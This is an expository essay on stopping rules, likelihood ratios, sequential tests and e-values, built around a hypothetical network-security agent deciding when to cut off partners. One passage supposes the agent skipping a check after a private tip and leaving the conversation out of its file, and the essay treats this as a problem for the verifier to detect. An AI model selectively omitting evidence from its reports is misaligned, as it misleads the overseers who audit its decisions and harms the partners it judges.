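When the company writes its rules, someone, possibly the verifier, has to decide which procedures the network agent may use. When a finished file arrives, the verifier has to decide how strongly it supports the conclusion that there was an attack. A person who accepts the stopping rule principle can ignore a noninformative stopping rule when judging the file and still care a great deal about it when approving the procedure.

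### Judging a file and approving a procedure

In the earlier log example, three-quarters of an attacker's entries look suspicious, compared with a quarter of an innocent partner's. Starting from a 0.3 probability that the partner is an attacker, the agent passes the 0.9 threshold when suspicious entries outnumber ordinary ones by three. The table compares three procedures for 1,000 partners, of whom 300 are attackers. As before, a wrongful cut-off costs $900,000 and a missed attack costs $100,000. Reading entries costs nothing.

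| Procedure | Attackers cut off | Innocent partners cut off | Mistakes among cut-offs | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read exactly three entries and act if all are suspicious | 127 | 11 | 8% | $27 million |
| Read until suspicious entries lead by three | 300 | 26 | 8% | $23 million |
| Read until suspicious entries lead by five | 300 | 3 | 1% | $3 million |

A file with three suspicious entries and nothing else could come from either of the first two procedures, and under both it is 27 times as probable from an attacker as from an innocent partner. The probability of an attack is therefore about 0.92, and the verifier would learn nothing more about the partner by asking which procedure the agent followed. But the choice of procedure matters to the company, because the first wrongly cuts off 11 partners and misses 173 attackers, while the second wrongly cuts off 26 and misses none.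 Requiring a lead of five would be better still, unless attackers can do a lot of damage in the extra time, since they would stay connected for ten entries on average instead of six.

Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, also argues that stopping rules matter before an experiment, because they affect its cost and its chances of error, but not afterwards, when the question is what the data show. Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, likewise assesses reliability in advance, by how well a planned procedure can be expected to tell the hypotheses apart. He concludes that both Bayesians and frequentists should refuse to use some forms of optional stopping.

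Fletcher objects that this advice doesn't help anyone who has to analyze a finished experiment that may have ignored it. Suppose the company approved stopping only at a lead of five, and the agent stopped at three. A verifier who accepts the stopping rule principle must concede that the file supports a probability of 0.92. If she therefore lets the cut-off stand, the agent has no reason to follow the approved procedure next time. To avoid this, she can use 0.92 as her estimate for the partner and order more reading before anyone acts, but still penalize the agent for stopping early.

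Fletcher proposes two possible requirements for making reliability part of the evidence. The strict one is that a result confirms a hypothesis only if the experiment had a low enough chance of misleading. The weaker one is that two experiments can't provide equal confirmation if they differ too much in reliability. In his fruit fly example, the flexible experimenter is more likely than the others to get favorable evidence, whether the hypothesis is true or false. When it is true, the flexible experimenter gets favorable evidence 86% of the time, compared with 60% for an experimenter who catches one fly and 71% for one who catches seven.

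Fletcher gives no general formula for how reliable an experiment has to be, and says the answer can depend on what is at stake. That makes sense for an acceptance policy, since the company has to weigh the consequences of error anyway. It is harder to accept in a measure of evidence, because the same file would then support an attack more or less strongly depending on how serious a mistake would be.

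### Finding out how the agent stopped

Sprenger also has a practical reason for ignoring stopping rules when judging data: researchers can lie about them. In his example, a researcher gets 29 successes in 46 trials. If she planned 46 trials, the p-value is 0.052, just too high to publish. If she claims she planned to stop at the seventeenth failure, it is 0.036. She hasn't changed any data, and her readers can't check what she intended. Sprenger prefers likelihood ratios because anyone can calculate them from the published data, and researchers can report their priors separately.

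In an earlier paper, *Stopping rules as experimental design*, Fletcher (2019) denies that intentions are so well hidden. Criminal courts regularly establish what a defendant intended, and psychologists measure intentions with questionnaires that predict behavior. He also cites the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in the 1960s and 1970s to have detected gravitational waves. Weber had not falsified data, and he made his design and analysis plan available to other researchers. When they couldn't reproduce his results, he lost credibility in that field. Fletcher concludes that scientists can discredit a bad design in the same way they discredit bad data.

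Weber's case shows that replication can discredit a result, but not that it would expose Sprenger's researcher, because repeating her experiment would test whether the effect is real, not when she had meant to stop. The company has an advantage because it can sometimes restart its agent and see what the agent does.

Some inquiries also end for unplanned reasons, such as a server failure. Sprenger thinks this makes it impossible to state a complete stopping rule, so a frequentist would have to throw away good data. Fletcher replies that the analysis requires only the probability of stopping at each point, not a list of every possible cause, and that analysts can ignore rare interruptions as physicists ignore tiny forces. If the rule is unknown, he would analyze the data under each plausible rule and report what the results have in common.

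Sprenger argues that a frequentist verifier has no general reason to delay her decision to find out which rule the agent used. Suppose the company uses a significance test, and the file is like the coin record from the previous section, with a p-value of 0.073 under one plan and 0.033 under the other. If the verifier waits and learns that the agent followed the second plan, she will approve cutting off the partner. If she assumes the first plan instead of waiting, she won't. Waiting gives a worse result on average if the partner is innocent and a better one if the partner is attacking. To choose between the two policies, the verifier needs some idea of how probable an attack is, which is the kind of prior that frequentists try to do without. Fletcher answers that this is a problem with using one fixed significance level for every design, not with every view according to which stopping rules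 matter.

### When the stop is evidence about the partner

The stopping rule principle applies only to noninformative stopping rules. Fletcher defines them formally, using the previous section's split between the probability of the items and the probability of the stopping decisions. Let θ be the truth about the partner, and let φ be whatever else affects when the agent stops. The stopping rule is noninformative if it meets three conditions:

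1. Given the items, the probability of the decisions to continue and finally to stop doesn't depend on θ.
2. Every possible value of θ is compatible with every possible value of φ.
3. If θ and φ have probabilities, they are independent of each other.

A rule that fails any of these conditions is informative, and the verifier should treat the stop as part of the evidence. Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, give the example of someone counting lions at a watering hole who has to stop because the lions chase them away. The count may be small, but the reason for stopping suggests that there are a lot of lions. This rule fails the first condition.

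An agent that skips the maintenance check because of a private tip also reveals something about the partner, as in the earlier example of the engineer. How much it reveals depends on how often such tips arise. Suppose the agent has reached 0.9, and a contact at the partner firm tells it about scheduled maintenance in half the cases where the partner is innocent and a fifth of the cases where the partner is attacking. If the agent hears about maintenance, it stops and leaves the conversation out of the file. Otherwise it runs the check.

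A verifier who knows about this habit can treat the skipped check as evidence. The agent skips the check for 50% of innocent partners but only 20% of attackers, so the skipped check has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. It lowers the odds of an attack from 9:1 to 3.6:1, a probability of about 0.78. The file no longer meets the threshold, although every item in it is true. If the agent had recorded the conversation, the verifier would have reached 0.78 from that item alone and learned nothing more from the decision to stop.

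This inference works only because the agent sometimes runs the check. If an agent always stops on reaching 0.9, whatever its contact says, the verifier learns nothing from its decision to stop and can leave the probability at 0.9. Such an agent is therefore easier to audit than one that uses private knowledge to decide when to stop.

The verifier may not know whether the agent has a contact. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it does, and that agents without a contact skip the check half the time for unrelated reasons. The agent then skips the check for 50% of innocent partners and 42.5% of attackers. The likelihood ratio is 0.85, which lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.88. The drop is small, but it puts a file that only just met the threshold below it.

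### Adjusting for a suspicious rule

A stopping rule that is noninformative for the investigator can still be informative for someone else. Colling and Szűcs describe an example from Gandenberger in which two researchers, Beth and Brooke, collect identical data. Beth had decided to continue until the likelihood ratio favored her hypothesis by a certain amount, while Brooke had fixed her sample size in advance. Karen, who has to act on the results, suspects that Beth chose her rule because a private pilot experiment had gone against the hypothesis. Karen therefore has a reason to trust the hypothesis less than she would from the data alone, because Beth's choice of rule is evidence about the pilot's result.

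Berger and Wolpert would use the prior to account for what the choice of stopping rule suggests. If an experimenter keeps sampling until an estimate excludes zero, an analyst may suspect that the experimenter chose this rule because the true value could well be zero. The analyst can then assign some prior probability to a value of exactly zero, without changing the likelihoods.

Colling and Szűcs object that adjusting the prior in this way risks looking ad hoc, because the adjustment depends on what the analyst thinks the experimenter thinks. Bayesians have long criticized frequentists for letting private intentions affect the analysis, and here they seem to do the same. Colling and Szűcs find the frequentist response more satisfactory because it refers to specific behavior. Fletcher adds that if learning the stopping rule changes the analyst's prior, the rule is informative. The stopping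 rule principle then doesn't apply, so the adjustment can't help to defend the principle.

It's also unclear which way to adjust. Mayo and Kruse ask why anyone should assume that a determined experimenter is trying to deceive. Perhaps the experimenter already knows the effect is real and wants to convince everyone else. Similarly, an agent that keeps sampling could be biased against the partner or have good grounds for suspicion that it can't put in the file.

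The complaint is fair if the analyst adjusts by intuition, but much weaker if the verifier has data on how agents behave. Suppose that in past cases agents chose the rule of sampling until they reached the threshold with 60% of the partners who turned out to be innocent and 40% of those who turned out to be attackers. The choice of rule then has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds for attacker over innocent. It would lower a 0.9 probability that the partner is an attacker to about 0.86, without anyone having to guess what the agent was thinking.

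Without such data, the verifier can still calculate how much more often agents could choose a rule for innocent partners than for attackers before a file's probability fell below 0.9. The file with three suspicious entries has a probability of 0.92, which stays at or above 0.9 as long as agents choose this rule at least seven-ninths as often for attackers as for innocent partners. If she seriously doubts that they do, she should ask for more evidence.

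### When the verifier has a different prior

An agent's reported probability combines its evidence with its prior. If the agent started at 0.3, a report of 0.9 means the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 21. If it started at 0.8, the ratio is only 2.25. A verifier whose own prior is 0.1 would reach 0.70 with the first file and 0.20 with the second. She therefore needs to calculate the probability from the items in the file, using either her own prior or one that the company has set for all its agents. If she accepted the reported figure, an agent could meet the threshold by starting with a higher prior.

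Recalculating also helps to catch mistakes, because an agent that stops on reaching a threshold tends to stop when it has overestimated the evidence. Suppose the odds of an attack are 3:1, and the next item is twice as probable from an attacker as from an innocent partner. The correct odds are then 6:1, a probability of 0.86. But half the time the agent overestimates the ratio as 3, gets odds of 9:1, and stops. The other half of the time it underestimates the ratio as 4/3, gets odds of 4:1, and continues. So whenever the agent stops at this point, it reports a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.86, even though it is equally likely to err in either direction.

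The verifier may also want to know in advance how often the agent will reach its threshold. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld considered this in another 1996 paper, *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*. They imagined an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but has a different prior. The earlier limit, p / q, implies that the investigator assigns a positive probability to never reaching the threshold. If the onlooker assigns positive probability to the same events as the investigator, the onlooker must also see some chance that the investigator will never reach it.

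The verifier can infer more if "attacker" and "innocent" each have one exact meaning. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.3 that its partner is an attacker, and stops at 0.9, will cut off at most 1 in 21 innocent partners, whatever anyone else's prior is. A verifier with a prior of 0.1 therefore expects the agent to reach its threshold in at most 0.1 + 0.9 / 21, or about 14%, of cases, while the agent itself expects to reach it in at most 33%. If the agent cuts off as many partners as these limits allow, the verifier will expect about 30% of those cut off to be innocent.

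The guarantee is much weaker when each hypothesis covers a range of possibilities, as Savage conceded for a mean just below zero. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined a case with normally distributed data, in which the chance of a false trigger approaches one as the true mean nears the boundary between the hypotheses.

The log entries behave similarly. Suppose the company counts a partner as innocent if fewer than half of the partner's entries look suspicious, and the agent cuts a partner off once suspicious entries outnumber the others by three. If a fraction θ of an innocent partner's entries look suspicious, the chance that the agent ever cuts it off is (θ / (1 − θ))³.

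| Share of entries that look suspicious | Chance of a wrongful cut-off |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 45% | 55% |
| 49% | 89% |
| 49.9% | 99% |

Two verifiers could therefore agree about how log entries arise and still disagree about whether the procedure is safe. A verifier who thinks most innocent partners are near 25% expects few wrongful cut-offs, while one who thinks most are near 45% expects the agent to cut off more than half of them. The company could settle the matter without a shared prior by promising protection only to partners below a certain level. If it chose 40%, it would need a lead of eight to keep each of those partners' risk below one in 21.

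### How the law treats a decision not to look

Courts and lawmakers have also had to decide how to treat someone who could have looked further and didn't. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. The company had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without saying that it had copied SEB's design, and the lawyer found none. The US Supreme Court ruled that a jury could treat the company as having known it was infringing a patent.

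This doctrine, called willful blindness, requires that a person believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. Recklessness or negligence isn't enough. An agent that stops at 0.9 with no private information would probably not meet the first condition, because it expects a clean maintenance check only 30% of the time. An agent whose contact has told it about the maintenance comes much closer, because it believes the check would find scheduled maintenance and skips it to keep that out of the file.

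Willful blindness depends on what a person believed, which can be hard to prove. Other rules impose a duty to look. The code of practice for criminal investigators in England and Wales, issued under a 1996 act, tells them to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point toward or away from the suspect. What is reasonable depends on the case. A maintenance check that costs $10,000 and is worth $45,000 would presumably count as reasonable. Under a rule like this, the verifier has to show only that a reasonable investigator would have run the check, not why the agent skipped it.

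Article 54 of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. An agent that rechecks only the clues in the partner's favor would seem to violate such a rule, unless it has reason to think those clues are more likely to be wrong.

American law requires less of police officers making an arrest. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), police had held a man for several days because his brother had been using his identity. The Supreme Court said the Constitution does not require officers to independently investigate every claim of innocence. In *Ricciuti v. New York City Transit Authority* (1997), a federal appeals court said officers who have probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest, need not eliminate every plausible claim of innocence before making an arrest. But another appeals court, in *Kingsland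 v. City of Miami* (2004), said officers may not investigate in a biased way or choose not to obtain facts that are easy to discover.

The police can stop early partly because an arrest is not the final decision. A conviction requires much stronger evidence, and the suspect can challenge the case in court first. The network agent's partner has no such protection if the agent both decides when the evidence is sufficient and cuts the partner off. The company therefore has more reason to copy the English duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry than the American rule for arrests.

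## Tests and commitments that hold whenever the inquiry stops

The company can't always find out why its agent stopped, so tests whose error rates don't depend on the reason would help. Some set in advance when the agent may check the evidence and how strong the evidence must be at each check. Others let the agent check and stop at any time, but require stronger evidence.

### Fixing the plan in advance

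Rubin describes preregistration as writing down hypotheses, methods and analyses in a time-stamped document before collecting data, so that readers can compare the plan with what the researchers did. The network agent could register a plan to collect 20 days of traffic and then run one test on failed log-ins. If the verifier found that the agent had acted on a test from day 10, she would know that the 5% error rate no longer applied.

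Rubin doubts that this adds much when researchers explain their choices, publish their data and show how the result changes under other reasonable analyses. In an example he takes from a cartoon, a researcher tests 20 colors of jelly bean separately for a link to acne and finds one only for green. Anyone with the data can see that there were 20 colors. His argument works well for choices the data can reveal, but the data don't show when the agent had planned to stop.

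A registered plan can also include several looks at the data. The company sets a total error rate, say 5%, and divides it among them. If each of five tests uses a significance level of 1%, the total false-trigger probability can't exceed 5%. Because the tests share data, the level can be slightly higher than 1% while keeping the total within 5%. The table gives two standard sets of boundaries for five equally spaced, two-sided tests with a total error rate of 5%. Stuart Pocock published the first in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published the second in 1979.

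| Look | p-value needed (Pocock) | p-value needed (O'Brien and Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundaries make it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which save most of the budget for the end, so that the last test is almost as lenient as a single test at 0.05. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed that the dates of the looks needn't be fixed, as long as the company decides beforehand how fast the budget is spent and the agent doesn't time its looks by the results. Whether or not the dates are fixed, the last look uses up the budget, so an agent that is still short of the boundary can't collect another week of data and test again.

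Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, determines after every observation whether to stop. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, compare it with the best fixed-sample test for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the fixed test needs 280 tosses and rejects fairness if at least 154 are heads. Wald's test multiplies a running likelihood ratio by 1.2 for each head and 0.8 for each tail. In their version, it stops and rejects fairness if the ratio reaches 20, or stops and accepts fairness if the ratio falls to 0.05. In simulations, its error rates were about 4%, and it took about 138 tosses on average when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased, about half as many as the fixed test.

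The number of tosses Wald's test saves depends on how often the coin lands heads. When the simulated coin landed heads 55% of the time, a rate between those of the two hypotheses, the test needed about 235 tosses on average.

Wald set both stopping levels in advance, but the upper level alone is enough to limit false triggers, because the earlier limit on likelihood ratios holds for every stopping rule.

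### Betting against a hypothesis

The easiest way to understand such guarantees is as a bet. Suppose someone says that a coin is fair, and a gambler who doubts it starts with $1. Before each toss she bets half of whatever she has on heads, at even odds. A head multiplies her capital by 1.5 and a tail by 0.5. Here is how she would do with nine heads and three tails in one possible order:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
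|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | H | H | T | H | H | H | H | T | H | H | H | T |
| Capital ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 2.85 | 4.27 | 6.41 | 9.61 | 4.81 |

She ends with $4.81. This matches the earlier likelihood ratio for nine heads and three tails, which was the same under either stopping plan.

If the coin is fair, each toss leaves her capital unchanged on average. Her final capital is therefore an e-value. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most one if that hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running measure that gives an e-value whenever the inquiry stops, provided the decision to stop uses only what has been observed so far.

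Ville's inequality is the guarantee that comes with an e-process. Let a be the false-trigger probability the company will accept, and suppose the agent acts when the gambler's capital reaches 1/a. We follow the gambler until her capital reaches 1/a or she has made N bets, and let r be the chance that it reaches 1/a.

1. If the null hypothesis is true, her capital at that point averages at most 1. A round she plays doesn't raise the average, and a round she sits out changes nothing.
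2. When she reaches the threshold, she has at least 1/a, and otherwise she has at least zero. So her average capital is at least r × (1/a).
3. Therefore r × (1/a) ≤ 1, which means r ≤ a.

The bound holds however large N is, so it holds even if the agent never has to stop. With a threshold of 20, the probability of a false trigger is at most 1 in 20.

The earlier limit of one in 21 for the network agent is an example of this. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, every likelihood ratio is an e-value when the null hypothesis is one exact possibility, but a null that covers many possibilities needs a special construction. The gambler's bet happens to work for one such null. If suspicious log entries take the place of heads, and an innocent partner can have any share θ of suspicious entries up to one half, then each entry multiplies the capital by 1.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 + θ on average,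 which is never more than one. The one-in-20 limit therefore protects each innocent partner, whereas a limit that relies on a prior for innocent partners protects them only on average.

### Where the unused error goes

The actual false-trigger probability is often below the limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the difference exactly. Part of the starting dollar goes to reaching the threshold, part goes to overshooting it, part is lost on unfavorable bets, and part stays with gamblers who never reach it.

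In the earlier log example, the likelihood ratio jumps from 9 to 27, so an agent with a threshold of 20 stops at 27. This happens for one innocent partner in 27. The account is then 20/27 for reaching the threshold plus 7/27 for overshooting it. The company could lower the threshold to 10 without cutting off any more innocent partners.

De la Peña and his coauthors use this accounting to find lower thresholds that stay valid however long the inquiry lasts. If the agent commits to a maximum number of observations, the threshold can be lower still, but the guarantee holds only up to that number.

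### Continuing in ways nobody planned

If the log entries leave the case undecided, the agent may then think of running a code scan. Shafer calls this "optional continuation", which means deciding, after seeing some data, whether and how to collect more, perhaps through experiments nobody had considered at the start. He uses "optional stopping" only for cutting short a fully planned inquiry.

The gambler bets the money she has left. Suppose the scan flags 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent partners, so that an incriminating result multiplies her money by 9 and a clean one divides it by 9. If the partner is innocent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, whatever happened before. Starting from $4.81, she ends with either $43 or 53 cents, and both are valid e-values. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) shows that e-values combined in this way generally keep their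 error guarantee when the decision to run another test depends on earlier results.

This removes most of the advantage of selective continuation. If the agent orders a second scan after a clean one, and the second is incriminating, the two results multiply to 1/9 × 9 = 1, which puts the agent back where it started.

The next experimenter can even be someone else. Ramdas and Wang imagine that Country A tests a vaccine, Country B is impressed but runs its own trial, and Country C then does the same. Each country multiplies the running total by its own e-value. A rich country might start vaccinating when the total reaches 20, while a poorer one that can't afford a trial waits until it reaches 100. Standard formulas for combining independent p-values don't allow trials to be combined this way, because the second trial wouldn't have been run if the first had been disappointing.

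Shafer requires the gambler to bet only the capital remaining from the previous bet and to report what she has when she stops, not the $9.61 she had after the eleventh toss. Ville's inequality still covers an agent that acts as soon as its capital reaches 20, even if the capital would have fallen later. But the highest level so far is not an e-value. After one toss, the higher of the gambler's starting and current capital is either $1.50 or $1, which averages $1.25, more than the $1 average allowed for an e-value.

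Ramdas and Wang add that experimenters may not leave out disappointing results and must decide how to score each batch before anyone sees the batch. They also warn that a single e-value of zero permanently erases all the evidence. Experimenters can prevent this by betting only half the capital each time, which replaces each e-value E with (1 + E)/2.

Shafer thinks it is careless to say, as he once did, that Ville's inequality *authorizes* optional continuation, because the usual theorem describes a betting strategy chosen in advance and real researchers improvise. He would start from the principle that a forecaster loses credibility when someone bets against the forecasts and makes a lot of money without risking more than the original stake. I find this principle easier to explain to a company than a probability distribution over everything its agent might have thought of.

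### Choosing a response after seeing the evidence

E-values also help when the company has more than one possible response. Suppose wrongly restricting the connection costs $180,000, wrongly cutting it off costs $900,000, and the company will accept an average loss of $9,000 per innocent partner. If it used only one of these responses, the company could restrict at a significance level of 5% or cut off at 1%. But if the agent restricts when the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05 and cuts off when it is lower, the average loss is 0.04 × $180,000 + 0.01 × $900,000, or $16,200.

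The agent would restrict a partner at an e-value of 20 and cut the partner off at 100. The loss then never exceeds $9,000 times the e-value. For innocent partners the e-value averages at most one, so the loss averages at most $9,000. Ramdas and Wang prove that any rule that stays within such a budget is equivalent to one based on an e-value.

### The price in data

An e-value has to be more extreme than a p-value to justify rejection. Bon (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, counts this among the e-value's advantages, but it means more data are needed. In the test of a fair coin against a 60% one, 154 heads in 280 tosses are enough for the fixed-sample test to reject the fair coin, although the likelihood ratio is 0.96, which very slightly favors the fair coin. A ratio of 20 takes 162 heads. Someone who looked only once, after 280 tosses, would detect the biased coin about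 79% of the time if they required that ratio, compared with 95% for the fixed-sample test.

Checking the ratio after every toss recovers much of this. An agent that stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20 has to allow for about 390 tosses to be 95% sure of detecting the biased coin, but if it can continue for as long as necessary, it needs only about 150 on average. The main drawback is a longer worst case.

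The one-in-20 guarantee holds for any bet that is fair under the null hypothesis, but a bet of the wrong size may never reveal that the null is false. A gambler who stakes half her capital on heads at every toss of the 60% coin will eventually lose nearly all of it, even though heads is more likely.

### Where the guarantee fails

All of this assumes that the null hypothesis describes innocent partners correctly. Half the log entries of the partner with the unusual backup system look suspicious, so for this partner the likelihood ratio in the log example is not a fair bet. Each entry either triples the ratio or divides it by three, which makes it grow by two-thirds on average. The company can protect this partner by switching to the gambler's bet from the coin example, which allows for innocent partners with up to half their entries suspicious. However, an attacker would then stay connected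 for about two dozen entries on average instead of six.

A test can also fail when someone chooses among bets after seeing the outcome. Suppose two gamblers start with $1 each, and one bets half her capital on heads while the other bets half on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, one has $1.50 and the other has 50 cents. Someone who reports only the winner will always report $1.50, so the maximum of two e-values need not be an e-value. The average of two e-values is still an e-value, and in this example it is always $1.

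The same reasoning works for any number of e-values:

average of (E₁ + … + Eₖ)/k = (average of E₁ + … + average of Eₖ)/k ≤ 1

Averaging firms' reports is safe whether or not the reports are independent, so it works even if the firms all subscribe to the same threat bulletin. Multiplying the reports as if they were independent is not safe in that case. If an agent uses the largest of k reports, its expected value is guaranteed only to be at most k. With five independent measures of suspicious traffic, an agent that acts when any one of them reaches 20 can have a false-trigger probability of up to 22.6%, the same as for the best of five significance tests.

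Averaging the five e-values means splitting the starting dollar into five bets of 20 cents, one on each measure. If four of the e-values fall to zero, the fifth has to reach 100 before the average is 20. An agent that graphs all five measures and then bets on the odd-looking one is taking the maximum, even if it calculates only one e-value. It can avoid this by betting on traffic it hasn't seen yet.

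The agent can also exploit what it knows about its sources. In the earlier example of five firms, a confirmation multiplied the evidence by 16, because each firm reported 80% of real attacks but accused only 5% of innocent partners. Suppose the agent knows that one firm competes with the partner and would accuse it half the time even if it were innocent. If that firm's answer is scored like the others', the average multiplier for an innocent partner is about 8, when it should be at most 1.

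The agent can follow promising leads, because a bet can depend on anything that has already happened. But the odds have to be fair given everything the agent knows when it picks the source. If the company can't find out what the agent knows, it can assume the worst-case false-report rate for every firm. If that rate is one half, each confirmation would count for a factor of only 1.6, and the agent would need seven in a row to reach 20.

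### Approving a product when the evidence reaches a preset level

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) applies an e-process to drug approval. A developer runs one trial after another and can quit at any time. The regulator sees every outcome, multiplies the e-values, and approves the drug once their product reaches 1/κ, where κ is the false-approval rate the regulator will accept. The regulator also reimburses a successful developer for a share of its research costs.

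They simulated an antibiotic that works for 65% of patients, against a required minimum of 50%, with κ set at 0.05. The developer could run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each. A trial cost $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, so four full trials would have cost slightly more than the $240 million the drug was expected to earn. With approval worth $2 billion to society, the best subsidy was about 11% of costs, which raised the net social benefit by about 5.5% compared with no subsidy. The sequential protocol did over 35% better than a single trial of up to 800 patients, even when the single trial had its own best subsidy.

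The limit on false approvals holds only if the developer reveals every outcome and the e-values are valid. Calculating the best subsidy requires further assumptions, including that the regulator knows what approval is worth to the developer. The model also leaves out the time needed to follow up with patients, which matters a great deal in real trials.

The particular e-value they use is poorly suited to drugs that are only modestly better than required. With a required minimum of 50%, each success multiplies the evidence by about 1.46 and each failure by 0.54, as if a gambler staked 46% of her capital on every patient. At that stake, the evidence for a drug that works for 60% of patients would tend to shrink as the trials went on. The protocol also permits other e-values, and one with a smaller stake would suit such drugs better.

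Limiting false approvals doesn't stop developers from testing drugs they know are useless. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of approval. The developer would expect to lose $5 million if approval were worth $100 million, but to gain $40 million if it were worth $1 billion. They suggest letting the amount a developer may earn rise with the evidence. If the regulator capped it at $10 million times the e-value, a useless drug would earn at most $10 million on average, which would only cover the trial.

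### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. This is hard to arrange when a language model produces the data, for example by labeling documents, because a researcher can try one prompt after another before registering the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it along with a list of eligible future models, and then run it on the first eligible model to come out.

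They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. The other was how often the second of two consecutive days in a food diary was lower in calories, which should be about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a run as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

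They also preregistered their own study on March 25, 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten. Of the 184 valid diary runs, 44 (24%) counted as hacks. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, close to the 73% observed. So the new model behaved much like fresh data, as the protocol requires, but many of the "hacks" may have been luck. The results are weaker evidence about prompts that someone has carefully tuned to mislead models in general.

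The protocol assumes that such prompts seldom transfer from one model to another, that the list of eligible models leaves no room for choice, and that nobody secretly registers many versions and reports the best. Waiting for a new model without committing to a procedure isn't enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations.

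The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short for a research project but too long for a company that may be under attack. If the network agent uses a language model to read its logs, the company could, instead of waiting, reserve a model that the agent can't query and run the agent's registered prompt on it.
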